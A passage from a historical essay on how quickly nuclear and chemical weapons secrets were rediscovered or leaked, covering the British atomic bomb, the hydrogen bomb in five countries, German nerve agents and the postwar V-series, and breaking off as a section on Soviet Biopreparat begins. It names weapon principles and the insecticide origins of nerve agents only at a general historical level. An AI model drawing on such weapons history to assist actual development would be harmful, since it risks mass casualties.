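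Their argument is mostly about making a bomb, so it is compatible with the Nth Country result, which is about producing a credible design on paper. But the two imply different values for a stolen blueprint, which should save a country years if it lacks written knowledge but much less time if it mainly lacks skill and factories.

### Britain's five years

Britain is a good test because it had more help than the Soviet Union. More than twenty people from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war they compiled a manual from memory. Fuchs's recollections were especially useful. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then ended American cooperation. Britain began its project in 1947 and tested a bomb in October 1952.

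| Country | Start and first test | Years | Design help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | 4 | Stolen diagram and description |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | 5 | Manual and Los Alamos veterans |
| France | 1955–1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955–1964 | 9 | Very little |

The dates are from MacKenzie and Spinardi. France took as long as Britain, apparently without copying a design or employing anyone who had designed a successful bomb. Britain's experience suggests that a good description was not the main thing other countries lacked. The veterans could list the components and explain the principle, roughly what the Nth Country physicists later managed from public sources, but the project still needed five more years. In 1944 British planners expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By the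 start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 outside its industrial workforce, over 1,000 of them on the weapon alone.

The tacit knowledge argument fits the British case better, but not perfectly. It predicts trouble wherever no British scientists had done the work themselves, and the team did struggle with the handling and metallurgy of plutonium, which its members knew only sketchily. But they also ran into practical problems in areas where they felt confident. Skill doesn't account for all of the five years, because other parts of the British state were slow to release staff and the country had less money for producing fissile material. The finished bomb differed from the American one partly by choice, since the British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled weapon. Later programmes could also buy equipment and read a larger open literature, so comparing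 total years can't isolate what Britain gained from its veterans.

### How much of the four years secrecy explains

Keeping the bomb's design secret barely delayed the Soviet Union, because Fuchs had passed the design to the Soviets before the monopoly began. Even without him, secrecy might have caused little delay. Groves estimated in September 1945 that the science would take three years and the industry five, so by his estimate a country working on both at once would have had the science two years before it had the factories. The delay came from building a nuclear industry and finding ore. The Combined Development Trust lengthened the search for ore by controlling supplies, which would have slowed the Soviets even if they had known everything about the Trust.

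Secrecy caused some of the industrial delay, because the Soviets had to work out production methods that the Smyth Report omitted and Fuchs's papers didn't fully cover. This may have added months, though the record doesn't show how much of that time they would have spent training workers and building plants anyway. But Fuchs's papers and the Smyth Report gave Khariton's team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had. Espionage may have saved the Soviets a few months to two years, so keeping the same information from their spies could have extended the monopoly by at most that long.

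The Franck Report also considered keeping secret the fact that the bomb worked. Its signatories suggested demonstrating the bomb to the United Nations on a desert or barren island, in the hope of an agreement on international control. They saw a case for delaying any demonstration only if agreement looked unlikely. Other nations might then enter the race reluctantly and on guesswork, although the signatories conceded that rivals might learn of the project anyway. Soviet intelligence already knew of it, but Stalin did not push for a Soviet bomb until 1945. Hiroshima may have shortened the American lead more than the Smyth Report did, because it gave Stalin a reason to mobilise the Soviet economy that reports of a foreign project had not.

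## The hydrogen bomb: five countries, 1951–1968

A hydrogen bomb, also called a thermonuclear bomb, gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei. Fusion needs extreme conditions, which weapons designers create with a fission bomb. The decisive step was a two-stage design, in which radiation from the fission bomb compresses and ignites a separate fusion component. Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam arrived at this design in the United States in early 1951, and Andrei Sakharov and his colleagues did so in the Soviet Union in spring 1954. Britain, China and France had tested it by 1968.

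Soviet spies delivered a working design for the fission bomb, but nobody has shown that any country stole a working design for the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs left Los Alamos in 1946 and could have learned there only of a scheme that later failed, though it contained one useful idea. The hydrogen bomb is therefore better evidence than the fission bomb of how quickly capable groups rediscover a closely guarded idea, even though every country after the first had some help.

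### How the Americans found it

At least two people independently had the idea of setting off fusion with a fission bomb. Tokutaro Hagiwara proposed it in a lecture in Kyoto in May 1941, and Enrico Fermi suggested something similar to Teller in New York that September, according to Goncharov's *Thermonuclear Milestones* (1996). Until 1950 Teller pursued a design known as the classical Super, in which a fission bomb would heat one part of a mass of heavy hydrogen and fusion would spread through the rest.

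President Truman committed the United States to a hydrogen bomb in January 1950. Within months, calculations by Ulam, Cornelius Everett and Fermi showed that the Super would be extremely expensive to ignite and would probably go out. In *The H-Bomb*, Hirsch and Mathews (1990) based this account on a secret history that the physicist Hans Bethe wrote in May 1952, which they obtained through a freedom of information request. Bethe concluded that every important point of the 1946 programme had been wrong.

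In early 1951 Ulam suggested using a fission bomb to compress a second device, and Teller proposed using the bomb's radiation instead of its shock wave. They wrote a joint report in March 1951. The United States exploded the first full-scale device, Mike, in the Pacific on 1 November 1952, less than 20 months later.

Bethe attributed the discovery to a series of accidents. One was that the planners of George, a smaller test in 1951, had happened to choose, from three possible mechanisms, the one that carried energy by radiation. He thought it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had taken a similar course. In a passage quoted in *"Different minds" in the H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020), he said more cautiously that it was impossible to judge whether the Soviets had made the same accidental discoveries. Teller later called radiation implosion, the use of radiation to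 compress the fuel, a relatively slight modification of ideas generally known in 1946.

Both men had a stake in the question. Bethe was answering the charge that Los Alamos had been slow, and the laboratory could not be blamed for the delay if the discovery was a lucky accident. Teller feared that Fuchs had given the Soviets a head start, which was more plausible if the last step was small. Four more countries later found the configuration, which suggests that it was less of a fluke than Bethe believed, although all four already knew that what they were looking for was possible.

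### Sakharov's layered design

The first thermonuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested had a different design. In 1946 Teller had proposed the Alarm Clock, a single device with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium. Sakharov arrived at the same arrangement in September and October 1948, and his colleagues called it the Sloika, after a layered pastry. Vitaly Ginzburg, in the same group, proposed using a solid fusion fuel.

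There is good evidence that Sakharov worked independently, much of it administrative. Goncharov, in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, reports that the decree creating the group, led by the physicist Igor Tamm, made no provision for its members to see intelligence. In March 1949 Khariton, the Soviet design chief, asked for Tamm to have access to stolen measurements of a fusion reaction. Officials refused to show the documents to "extra" people, but agreed to send the numbers without saying where they came from. Because of Soviet secrecy, the group did not receive the numbers until 27 April, twelve days after the *Physical Review* had published similar data in the United States. Ginzburg learned from them that his fuel was far better than he had thought.

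Some hints could have reached Sakharov by other routes. An American magazine article of July 1948 discussed a bomb combining fission and fusion, although it didn't mention layers. Goncharov also allows that an intelligence report from October 1947 may have reflected Teller's choice of fuel for the Alarm Clock. In Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Gennady Gorelik, a historian of science and biographer of Sakharov, nevertheless sees no serious doubt that the layered bomb was an original Soviet invention.

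For about two years, therefore, only the United States had Teller's idea. It gained little from this lead because it chose to build a very large fission bomb instead of a moderate-sized Alarm Clock. The Soviet Union tested the layered bomb on 12 August 1953, with a yield of about 400 kilotons (equivalent to 400,000 tons of TNT).

If the Soviet layered bomb counts as a hydrogen bomb, the Soviets were only nine months behind Mike. Four days before its test, Premier Georgy Malenkov announced that the Americans no longer had a monopoly, according to the Nuclear Museum. But Bethe, who chaired the American committee that analysed the fallout, said that it was not a true hydrogen bomb. The abstract of *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) likewise rejects the conventional figure of about ten months and puts the gap between corresponding designs at three years. Three years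 is the right figure for the two-stage secret, because the layered bomb had only one stage and Soviet attempts to make it much more powerful failed.

### What Fuchs handed over in 1948

In 1946 Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann proposed a new way to ignite the classical Super, in what is usually called their patent. Radiation from a fission bomb would compress a small starter charge, which would then light the main fuel. On 13 March 1948 Fuchs met a Soviet intelligence officer in London and gave him papers describing such a scheme. Goncharov thinks the papers probably matched the patent broadly. The Soviet Union had a written description of radiation implosion three years before Teller and Ulam made it the basis of a whole weapon.

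These documents contained part of the eventual answer. Hirsch and Mathews, who wrote before Russia released them, were therefore too harsh in calling what Fuchs knew about the hydrogen bomb "worse than worthless". But they were right that the scheme as a whole was a dead end, and the Soviets kept working on their own version of the Super until the end of 1953.

A report that Khariton drafted in December 1950 suggests why the useful part went unnoticed. Soviet physicists believed that they could ignite the starter charge by shock alone, which seemed simpler. Goncharov explains in *The Race Accelerates* that they made Fuchs's arrangement a backup and never analysed it. American physicists, who had access to the same hint, began studying a similar arrangement intensively in October 1949 and used it in the George test, from which Teller extrapolated in 1951.

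The papers did have a large effect on Soviet politics. Stalin received a translation on 20 April 1948. On 10 June his government ordered the Physics Institute in Moscow to set up a theory group under Tamm within 48 hours, and Sakharov thought of the layered design while working in that group. Fuchs's leak therefore helped bring about an independent discovery by persuading Soviet leaders that the Americans were making progress.

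### What happened in spring 1954

Sakharov was still keeping state secrets when he wrote his memoirs, which mention three ideas without explaining them. The First Idea was his layers, the Second was Ginzburg's fuel, and the Third was the two-stage configuration with radiation implosion. He had part of the Third Idea in January 1949, when he suggested compressing the layered bomb with an additional plutonium charge, but he didn't know how to compress it evenly.

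On 14 January 1954 Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich, who led the other main theory group, sent Khariton a sketch of a two-stage bomb in which hot gas would compress the fusion component. The memo shows no sign that they had thought of using radiation. Goncharov dates that discovery to March and April. The only document from the period with evidence of who deserved the credit is a progress report of 6 August, which names Zeldovich, Sakharov and Yuri Trutnev and describes a team effort. The dispute over whether the Soviets found the idea independently is mostly about the fifteen weeks between mid-January and the end of April.

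Witnesses remembered these weeks differently. Yuri Romanov, a close associate of Sakharov, said the idea began when Sakharov called the theorists together and explained how heavy walls would reflect radiation. Viktor Adamskii, who worked with Zeldovich, remembered Zeldovich bursting into his study and exclaiming that they should release the radiation. Lev Feoktistov, another of Zeldovich's associates, thought the idea had come too suddenly to be wholly Soviet. Sakharov himself wrote that several people, including him, had apparently had it at the same time. Gorelik finds this wording strange because Sakharov had claimed the First Idea without hesitation.

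#### Fallout from the American tests

Hirsch and Mathews argue that American tests may have revealed the idea. Heavy elements in Mike's debris had absorbed so many neutrons that a skilled analyst could infer that the fuel had been strongly compressed. Bethe told them that the debris could "definitely" have helped the Soviets learn this. In 1952 Vannevar Bush had urged the Secretary of State to postpone Mike. He later testified that he was sure the test had been valuable to the Soviets, because he had seen how much American scientists learned from the debris of the first Soviet fission bomb.

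All of this shows that the Soviets had an opportunity. Hirsch and Mathews concede that they don't know whether the Soviets took it, and Bethe said he couldn't prove they had. Carson Mark, who succeeded Bethe as head of theory at Los Alamos, doubted the Soviets could have deduced the design from the debris. According to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*, Teller and others thought Sakharov was clever enough to have invented the design without help.

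The Russian journal *Uspekhi Fizicheskikh Nauk* reprinted the fallout article in 1991 to invite a response from Soviet weapons scientists. Secrecy rules helped delay their answer until 1996, when Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov published the insiders' history, *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*. Khariton insisted that the hydrogen bomb was Soviet work, and his admission that the fission bomb was a copy makes him more credible. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague did collect fresh snow after the Mike test to look for traces, but a chemist poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

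Soviet documents give a better reason to doubt the fallout hypothesis. A month after Mike, Lavrenti Beria, the political head of the nuclear programme, told his scientists that the Americans seemed to have tested a device of the layered type. Over a year later, the January memo still did not include radiation implosion. The debris would have revealed strong compression, but much less about how to achieve it. Sakharov had wanted to achieve such compression with a fission bomb since 1949, but the Soviets did not yet know how.

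#### The existence proof of March 1954

Goncharov thinks that Bravo, the American test of 1 March 1954, prompted the discovery. The Soviets had just abandoned their version of the Super and were finding that the layered design could not be made much larger. They learned from news of the enormous American explosion that some effective method existed. A two-stage bomb was their only remaining candidate, so they reviewed everything they knew about it.

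Goncharov worked in Sakharov's group at the time and later played a key part in declassifying the Soviet archives, so he knows both the people and the papers. His explanation also fits the dates. But Gorelik objects that there is no evidence anyone in the Soviet project noticed in 1954 that Bravo's yield was about 40 times that of the layered bomb. And even if Bravo explains why the physicists tried again, it may not explain why they thought of radiation.

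#### Fuchs's papers and a possible second spy

Gorelik suggests that Sakharov thought of using radiation himself and told Zeldovich, who recognised the idea he had overlooked in Fuchs's papers six years earlier. Zeldovich then supplied details from the papers without saying where they came from, so Sakharov believed that others had been close to the same idea. This would explain the odd passage in the memoirs, but the evidence is circumstantial. Gorelik's account also requires that Sakharov never saw the papers, but Goncharov infers from a work plan of June 1949 that Sakharov already knew about the ignition schemes from Soviet intelligence.

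Thomas Reed, a former American weapons designer, believes that the Soviets had another spy. He and Danny Stillman made that case in a book, and historians called it sketchy but worth investigating, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009). Feoktistov's recollection offers the case some support. He said that no drawings or accurate data had come from outside, but that a few words would have been enough for Sakharov and Zeldovich. No document confirms that anyone passed on such words.

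#### What secrecy cost the Soviets

The Soviet Union certainly rediscovered the configuration after an existence proof, and it had a partial hint in its files. The surviving evidence isn't enough to tell whether anyone used the hint. Goncharov's explanation seems the most likely because it doesn't assume an undocumented spy, and it is compatible with Zeldovich remembering what he had read.

Once they had the idea, the Soviets moved as fast as the Americans had. They tested their first two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955, about 20 months after the discovery, and the Americans had tested Mike about 20 months after the Teller–Ulam report. The Soviet test therefore came three years later nearly entirely because the Soviets had the idea later. Secrecy probably delayed them by somewhat less than three years, because in 1951 they didn't yet have the fuel production and calculation methods that they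 developed for the layered bomb. The American lead in usable weapons was even smaller. Mike was an experimental device, and the Soviet Union dropped a thermonuclear bomb from an aircraft in 1955, a year before the United States did.

### Britain, China and France

In 1954 Britain decided to build a hydrogen bomb. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos knew the laboratory's ideas as of 1946, but the United States did not share its later designs until 1958. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the British got the idea from debris of the Soviet test of November 1955, which the Americans had given them for their opinion. If so, the United States accidentally gave Britain the secret while still refusing to share it officially.

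Bethe said that he had heard this from the British in 1960, so it is better evidence than anybody has for the Soviet case. It is still a memory of a conversation almost thirty years earlier, and one detail is wrong. Bethe compared the time the British needed with the three years between Mike and the Soviet test, but Britain first tested a two-stage device in May 1957, only 18 months after the Soviet explosion. British theorists also appear to have been working on staged designs before that explosion, so the debris may have confirmed an idea they already had. They disagree about who had it first. John Ward, a physicist who spent part of 1955 at the Aldermaston weapons laboratory, later claimed the credit. The May 1957 test had a disappointing yield, and Britain's first full success came on 8 November 1957.

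Chinese accounts credit China's design to the theorist Yu Min, who worked it out with colleagues in Shanghai in late 1965. China tested the principle at reduced yield in December 1966 and a full-scale bomb on 17 June 1967. Soviet advisers had helped China's nuclear programme until 1960, but nobody has shown that they passed on the two-stage design. Bethe called China's speed a puzzle he could not solve. China is unlikely to have learned the design from fallout, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had moved their tests underground under a treaty of 1963. Published science is a more plausible source of help. In 1959 Alastair Cameron had suggested in a Canadian physics journal that the isotopes in Mike's debris showed the fuel had been significantly compressed.

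In France, Michel Carayol proposed the configuration in 1967, but his superiors did not immediately adopt it. Pierre Billaud, a senior physicist in the programme, later wrote that William Cook, who had helped to lead the British project, sent a message through a French attaché in London that autumn. On Billaud's account, the message confirmed that Carayol was right and ended the argument over competing proposals. France tested its bomb on 24 August 1968. How much longer the French would have taken without Cook is disputed. His message can't have given Carayol the idea, but it may have saved the French the time needed to test the alternatives.

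### Two sets of intervals

The table counts each country's first full-scale success with a two-stage bomb.

| Country | First fission test | First full-scale two-stage test | Years between the two | Years after Mike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
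| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 | 14.6 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 | 15.8 |

Counting the earlier tests of May 1957 and December 1966 would shorten the British and Chinese figures by about half a year each.

Only the United States found the two-stage configuration from nothing. The other four countries already knew that a thermonuclear bomb could work. The Soviet Union, Britain and France each had at least one partial hint as well, while China, as far as anyone has shown, had only that knowledge and open publications. Sakharov's layered design of 1948 came closest to a rediscovery from nothing, because no country had yet tested a thermonuclear bomb.

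China's short interval is misleading because a group of Chinese theorists began work on the hydrogen bomb around the end of 1960, nearly four years before the country's first fission test. They took about five years to find the configuration, compared with roughly nine for the Americans, who began in 1942, and nearly eight for the Soviets, whose first theory group began in 1946. The Chinese also knew from the start that hydrogen bombs worked, and China's leaders gave the project high priority.

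France developed its fission and hydrogen bombs largely one after the other. It spent the early 1960s turning its fission bomb into a weapon that its air force could use, while only a few theorists worked seriously on fusion. Its plant for highly enriched uranium did not reach full production until 1967. President de Gaulle then demanded a hydrogen bomb quickly, and the physicists delivered one within about two years. Bethe added that the French collected fallout less well than the Americans, but the project's low priority explains more of the delay. The 15.8 years between Mike and the first French hydrogen bomb test are a poor measure of how well the United States kept its secret, because France had no fission bomb for the first seven and made no great effort on fusion for most of the rest.

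### The *Progressive* case

The public learned the secret after all five governments had it. In 1978 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist and former Air Force pilot with little scientific training, set out to discover how the hydrogen bomb worked. Without access to classified documents, he read encyclopedias and other published sources, toured weapons plants and interviewed scientists and officials. He wanted to show that secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear weapons. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, agreed to print his article.

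In March 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine from publishing Morland's article. It relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anybody thinks of it, even a private citizen using public sources. Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction because he feared that mistakenly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. People could now infer from the lawsuit that Morland was close to the truth, which they could not have known from the article alone. Others then went looking for information about the design. A researcher found sensitive weapons reports on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, and Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, wrote a letter describing his own version of the design. A Wisconsin newspaper published the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next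 day.

*The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November 1979 and his corrections a month later. Like the physicists of the Nth Country Experiment, he had worked only on paper. He also knew that the bomb worked, and he could test his guesses on people who knew how it worked. In September 1980 the Department of Energy declassified a one-sentence description of the principle, which Hirsch and Mathews quote. The Soviet Union had found the configuration three years after Teller and Ulam did. The public learned it more than 28 years after them, and official confirmation took more than 29 years.

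## German nerve agents and the postwar V-series

Nerve agents are poisons that disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles. A German chemist discovered the first one in 1936, and Germany kept them secret until its defeat in 1945. In the early 1950s, at least three companies discovered a second family, the V-series, within about two years of each other. Both discoveries came from insecticide research on organophosphorus compounds (carbon compounds that contain phosphorus), yet the first secret lasted at least four times as long as the second.

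### Tabun, sarin and soman

Gerhard Schrader was looking for new insecticides at IG Farben, the largest German chemical company. He made tabun at its Leverkusen laboratory on 23 December 1936, according to the Collaborative on Health and the Environment's *Gerhard Schrader*. Tabun was far too poisonous for farmers to use. The New Atlantis' *The Future of Chemical Weapons* recounts how the German army took over its development. Schrader found sarin in 1938, and OUPblog credits the Nobel laureate Richard Kuhn with soman in 1944. The three compounds became known as the G-agents.

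| Agent | Discovery | Time until Germany's defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Tabun | December 1936 | 8 years and 4 months |
| Sarin | 1938 | About 7 years |
| Soman | 1944 | About a year |

Germany produced 12,000 tonnes of tabun but did not use it in battle. In a chapter of Jonathan Tucker's *Double-Edged Innovations*, the historians Caitríona McLeish and Brian Balmer (2010) write that the Allies learned of the new weapons only near the end of the war, when they stumbled on munitions filled with tabun. Soviet troops overran a tabun factory in what is now Poland. McLeish and Balmer also mention intelligence reports that the Soviets dismantled a German nerve agent plant and reassembled it in Stalingrad. Britain took large stocks.

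Capture ended all three secrets at about the same time, so the figures don't show how hard each agent was to discover. Soman stayed secret for about a year because Kuhn discovered it a year before Germany lost. Tabun might have stayed secret for much longer than eight years if the war had gone on. Capture can also give a rival more than espionage does. Klaus Fuchs could pass the Soviets only papers about the atomic bomb, whereas the Soviet army acquired a working nerve agent factory.

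### Why the Allies did not find out

The Allies had some chance both of discovering nerve agents themselves and of hearing about them from Germans. Scientists had published work on toxic organophosphorus compounds for decades, and during the war Bernard Saunders and his colleagues at Cambridge studied such compounds for the British government. They knew that some of these compounds were potent poisons, but they did not discover the German agents.

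A leak doesn't end a secret if the people who receive it don't believe it. In 1943 a captured German chemist told British interrogators about a powerful new gas, but nobody acted on his warning. One prisoner's unconfirmed story was weak evidence, and it was harder to believe because British and American experts tended to assume they were ahead of Germany in this field. The CIA made a similar mistake a few years later when it trusted old geological surveys over an informant's report about Soviet uranium.

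Nobody outside Germany rediscovered tabun, probably because very few laboratories were making compounds of this type and testing how poisonous they were. The war cut Germany off from British and American chemists, but that doesn't explain why nobody else found tabun in the two years and eight months between Schrader's discovery and the start of the war.

### Ambros and Hitler, May 1943

German experts made the opposite mistake of crediting the Allies with weapons they did not have. The best evidence comes from Otto Ambros, an IG Farben chemist who directed the German committee on poison gas. At his war crimes trial, he told the Nuremberg Military Tribunal that he had flown to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia for a conference on 15 May 1943 and reported there that production of most gases had not met even half of the General Staff's requirements.

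Hitler asked what the other side was doing. Ambros answered that some countries could probably make more mustard gas, the main blistering agent of the First World War, than Germany could. Hitler replied that Germany at least had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros told him that tabun was probably known abroad, because it had been described in print since 1902 and sarin appeared in patents. He added that if Germany used these gases, other countries would soon copy them and make much more.

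The claim about 1902 appears to be false. Frank Dinan, an American chemistry professor, searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no reference to tabun, according to HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?*. IG Farben had a patent, but it was secret. Dinan argues that Ambros, as a member of the company's board, must have known this, and that he deliberately misled Hitler to prevent a gas war. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, opposed the use of gas and had brought Ambros to the meeting.

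Dinan's search shows that Ambros was wrong, but not that he was lying. Ambros's testimony counts against the theory that he tricked Hitler out of using nerve gas. If he had, he would have had good reason to tell the court, yet he claimed only to have given the objective opinion of a technical expert. He may have remembered a paper on a related compound, or assumed that foreign chemists had got as far as his own company.

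### What the Germans read into American journals

AirVectors' *A History Of Chemical Warfare* attributes the German belief to a different cause, the disappearance of organophosphorus poisons from American scientific journals at the start of the war. German researchers concluded that military censors were hiding an American nerve gas, but the censors were actually protecting the insecticide DDT, which the Allies needed against typhus and malaria.

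This story is less well documented than Ambros's testimony. The explanation on AirVectors, a popular website, contains a chemical error, since DDT is not an organophosphorus compound. Censorship of DDT alone would not have removed papers on organophosphorus poisons, although a wider restriction on insecticide research might have. American officials did keep DDT out of the press for part of the war, and Time's *Science* column reported when they lifted the restriction. But in his account of the 1943 meeting, Ambros mentions only the supposed publication of 1902 and the patents. If the gap in the journals influenced German thinking, it may have done so at a lower level, among researchers and intelligence officers.

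The inference was also weak. A gap in the journals shows that a government considers a subject sensitive, but not what the government has discovered. Flerov had been right to infer an atomic bomb project from missing physics papers, but American censors had other reasons to restrict research on poisons and insecticides. Missing papers are good evidence of a weapon only if censors would probably have allowed their publication otherwise.

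### How much the mistake restrained Germany

According to several accounts, the mistaken belief that the Allies had nerve agents helped keep Germany from using its own. The accounts disagree about who held that belief. The publisher's summary of Tucker's history *War of Nerves*, which America Reads (2007) reproduces, attributes it to German intelligence. Chemistry World's *Toxic*, a review of another history, says IG Farben executives misinformed Hitler. The University of Birmingham's *Nerve gas* says the Germans assumed the Allies had them because the principles behind them were common knowledge. All three could be right, since the assumption could have spread through the company, the army and the intelligence services. They could also be versions of one story that goes back to Ambros.

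Germany had other reasons for restraint:

- Fear of retaliation with ordinary gas. Ambros had told Hitler that other countries could outproduce Germany in mustard gas, so Germany would have faced heavy retaliation even if its monopoly on tabun was real.
- Lack of preparation. The historian Schmidt cites Edward Spiers, who considers this a principal reason why the major powers did not use chemical weapons against each other. The production shortfall that Ambros reported fits this view.
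- The German way of fighting. *History.com* points out in *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* that gas dropped by bombers would have contaminated ground that German troops then had to cross. This mattered less after 1943, when Germany was mostly retreating.

Some of Hitler's closest associates, Martin Bormann, Joseph Goebbels and Robert Ley, still urged him to use nerve agents (International Churchill Society, 2022). Ambros told the Nuremberg Military Tribunal that Speer summoned him again in August 1944 because the advocates of gas had renewed their proposal, and that he gave the same advice. By then the Allies had landed in Normandy, and Germany was losing on both fronts.

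Raymond Zilinskas, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons control, called Hitler's restraint "a real mystery" in Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017). The mistaken belief probably strengthened the case against using gas, since it removed the one advantage Hitler thought he had. But fear of ordinary retaliation could have been enough on its own, and no document shows why he decided against using gas.

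Ambros's argument about copying would have held even if he had known that the Allies had no nerve agents. Germany had kept the secret for years, but the first attack would have shown the Allies that such a weapon was possible and given their chemists samples to analyse. If they could then have copied the gas quickly, as Ambros expected, Germany's advantage would have lasted only until the Allies had built their own factories.

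### Three companies and the V-series

After the war the insecticide industry grew rapidly, and many companies began working on organophosphorus compounds. McLeish and Balmer report that at least three independently discovered a new group of insecticides between 1952 and 1953. These compounds led to the V-series, which includes VX.

The British discovery is the best documented. Ranajit Ghosh and J. F. Newman worked in Kent for Plant Protection Limited, a company partly owned by Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). Ghosh probably first made the insecticide later called Amiton in early 1952, although one source says 1948. The company applied for a patent in November 1952, and the details became public in 1955.

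Schrader also worked on these compounds in the 1950s, at Bayer, one of the companies that succeeded IG Farben. He had no known competitor when he discovered tabun, but now he was one of several chemists pursuing the same kind of compound. Military Wiki's *Nerve agent* notes a third line of work by Lars-Erik Tammelin at the Swedish Institute of Defense Research, who studied the compounds closely enough that some chemists named them after him.

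Tammelin's independence is harder to establish than Ghosh's. Military Wiki gives no date for his work, and Discover's *VX Nerve Agent* suggests that military scientists in Sweden, Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union took an interest in the compounds after noticing how toxic they were. If so, the Swedish work may have followed the companies' discoveries. The case for independence is stronger for the companies, because a rival could not have read the details of Ghosh's work before 1955. But they all knew about the German agents and could draw on the same earlier research. McLeish and Balmer describe the V-series as a short step once scientists understood how the G-agents worked. According to the University of Bristol's *The History of Nerve Agents*, Soviet scientists had predicted that compounds of this class would be active.

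### From pesticide to weapon

In February 1952 the board that advised Porton Down, the British government's chemical warfare laboratory, concluded that further changes to the known nerve gases would probably yield little of value. Ghosh was probably making Amiton at about the same time.

Porton Down had already asked industry for help. In January 1951 A. E. Childs, an official at the Ministry of Supply, asked the chemical manufacturers' association to circulate a request for unusually toxic compounds. The responses contained little of interest, partly because companies wanted to protect their commercial secrets. The ministry therefore introduced code numbers so that scientists at Porton Down would not know which company had supplied a compound. In July 1953 it wrote directly to 19 firms, and the association contacted 25. The letters said the government needed the information to plan protection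 against new weapons. McLeish and Balmer call this claim disingenuous.

By then Plant Protection had already passed on the important compound. McLeish and Balmer conclude from British archives that it was Amiton, or something very close to it, and that Porton Down received it between 1951 and 1953, most likely in late 1952 or early 1953. Porton Down recorded it under the code C11 and did not realise at first that it had the same structure as another compound in its files. In November 1953 a member of the advisory board called it "an entirely new lead" in a field that everyone had thought exhausted.

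The archives don't show who discovered the next compound, VE. Porton Down knew of its properties by the end of 1953, and Ghosh applied for a patent on it in June 1955. Either the company told the government about VE or each found it separately, in which case secrecy between partners in the same country made them duplicate work.

Britain told American and Canadian military scientists about the discovery by May 1954. At the time, the advisory board did not know whether the Soviet Union had it too. In February 1957 the US Army selected VX for large-scale production. ICI began selling Amiton in 1954 and withdrew it around 1958 because it was too dangerous to people.

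Fewer groups were looking for a weapon than the number of insecticide companies suggests. When the ministry wrote to industry again in 1957, Fisons replied that it stopped work on any compound that proved exceptionally toxic to mammals. Glaxo and Shell said they seldom made such substances. A company might therefore find a new nerve agent and drop it without learning what it was. Amiton became the starting point for a weapon because military officials were asking companies for their failed compounds.

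McLeish and Balmer write that the secret of the V-agents leaked and had spread to the Soviet Union and France by the late 1950s, which is roughly five to seven years after Ghosh's work of 1952. They don't describe the leak, and some of the spread may have come from open sources. The Amiton patent was public from 1955, and *Nature* reported in 1957 that the insecticide was highly toxic to people. Either publication gave military laboratories good reason to look at the whole class of compounds. From 1960 chemists in seven countries published on V-agents, and in 1975 British journalists found the supposedly secret VX patent in a public library.

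### Comparing the two secrets

| | G-agents | V-series |
|---|---|---|
| Groups known to have found them independently | One company, then Kuhn in the same country | At least three companies |
| Time until an independent rediscovery | None in over 8 years | 2 years at most, on the usual dates |
| Groups working on similar compounds | Few | Many insecticide companies |
| Earlier knowledge | Decades of papers on related compounds | The same papers, plus the German agents |
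| Patents | Secret | Amiton's published in 1955 |
| Isolation by war | 5 years and 8 months | None |

The commercial motive was present in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference by itself, but more companies shared it in the second case. IG Farben seems to have been almost alone in the 1930s, whereas by 1952 several companies were competing to sell the same type of product. Competition also gave them a reason to patent their results, and an ordinary patent eventually makes a company's findings public.

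If rivals had been finding tabun at a constant combined rate of 0.36 a year, there would have been only a 5% chance that none would find it for 8.3 years. The true rate was probably lower, and the expected wait longer than 2.8 years. For the V-series, at least two more companies followed the first within two years, which suggests a rate of one a year or more. That is probably too high for the field as a whole, because people notice the V-series as a case of multiple discovery. Even so, on this rough comparison, the two rediscovery rates still seem to differ by a factor of about three or more.

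We can't tell how much of this difference came from the additional companies and how much from the captured German agents, since both arrived after 1945. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *The Problem of Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1975) argues that secrecy about these weapons mainly keeps the public ignorant, because governments find things out for themselves. That is plausible for the V-series, which reached five governments within a decade. But it doesn't fit tabun, which the British and American governments failed to discover in eight years, even with a prisoner's description of it.

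## The Soviet Biopreparat programme, 1973–1992

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. Over the next two years it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian but worked mainly on those weapons. The fullest account, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describes a programme that lasted 65 years and involved 65,000 people. They interviewed about a dozen of its former scientists, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the book by the Federation of American Scientists. The Russian archives on the subject are closed.

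The main secret of the Soviet programme was its existence and size, which outsiders could learn only from a leak or by inference. With the hydrogen bomb and the nerve agents, governments were mainly trying to protect a design or a compound.

### Weapons work in civilian institutes

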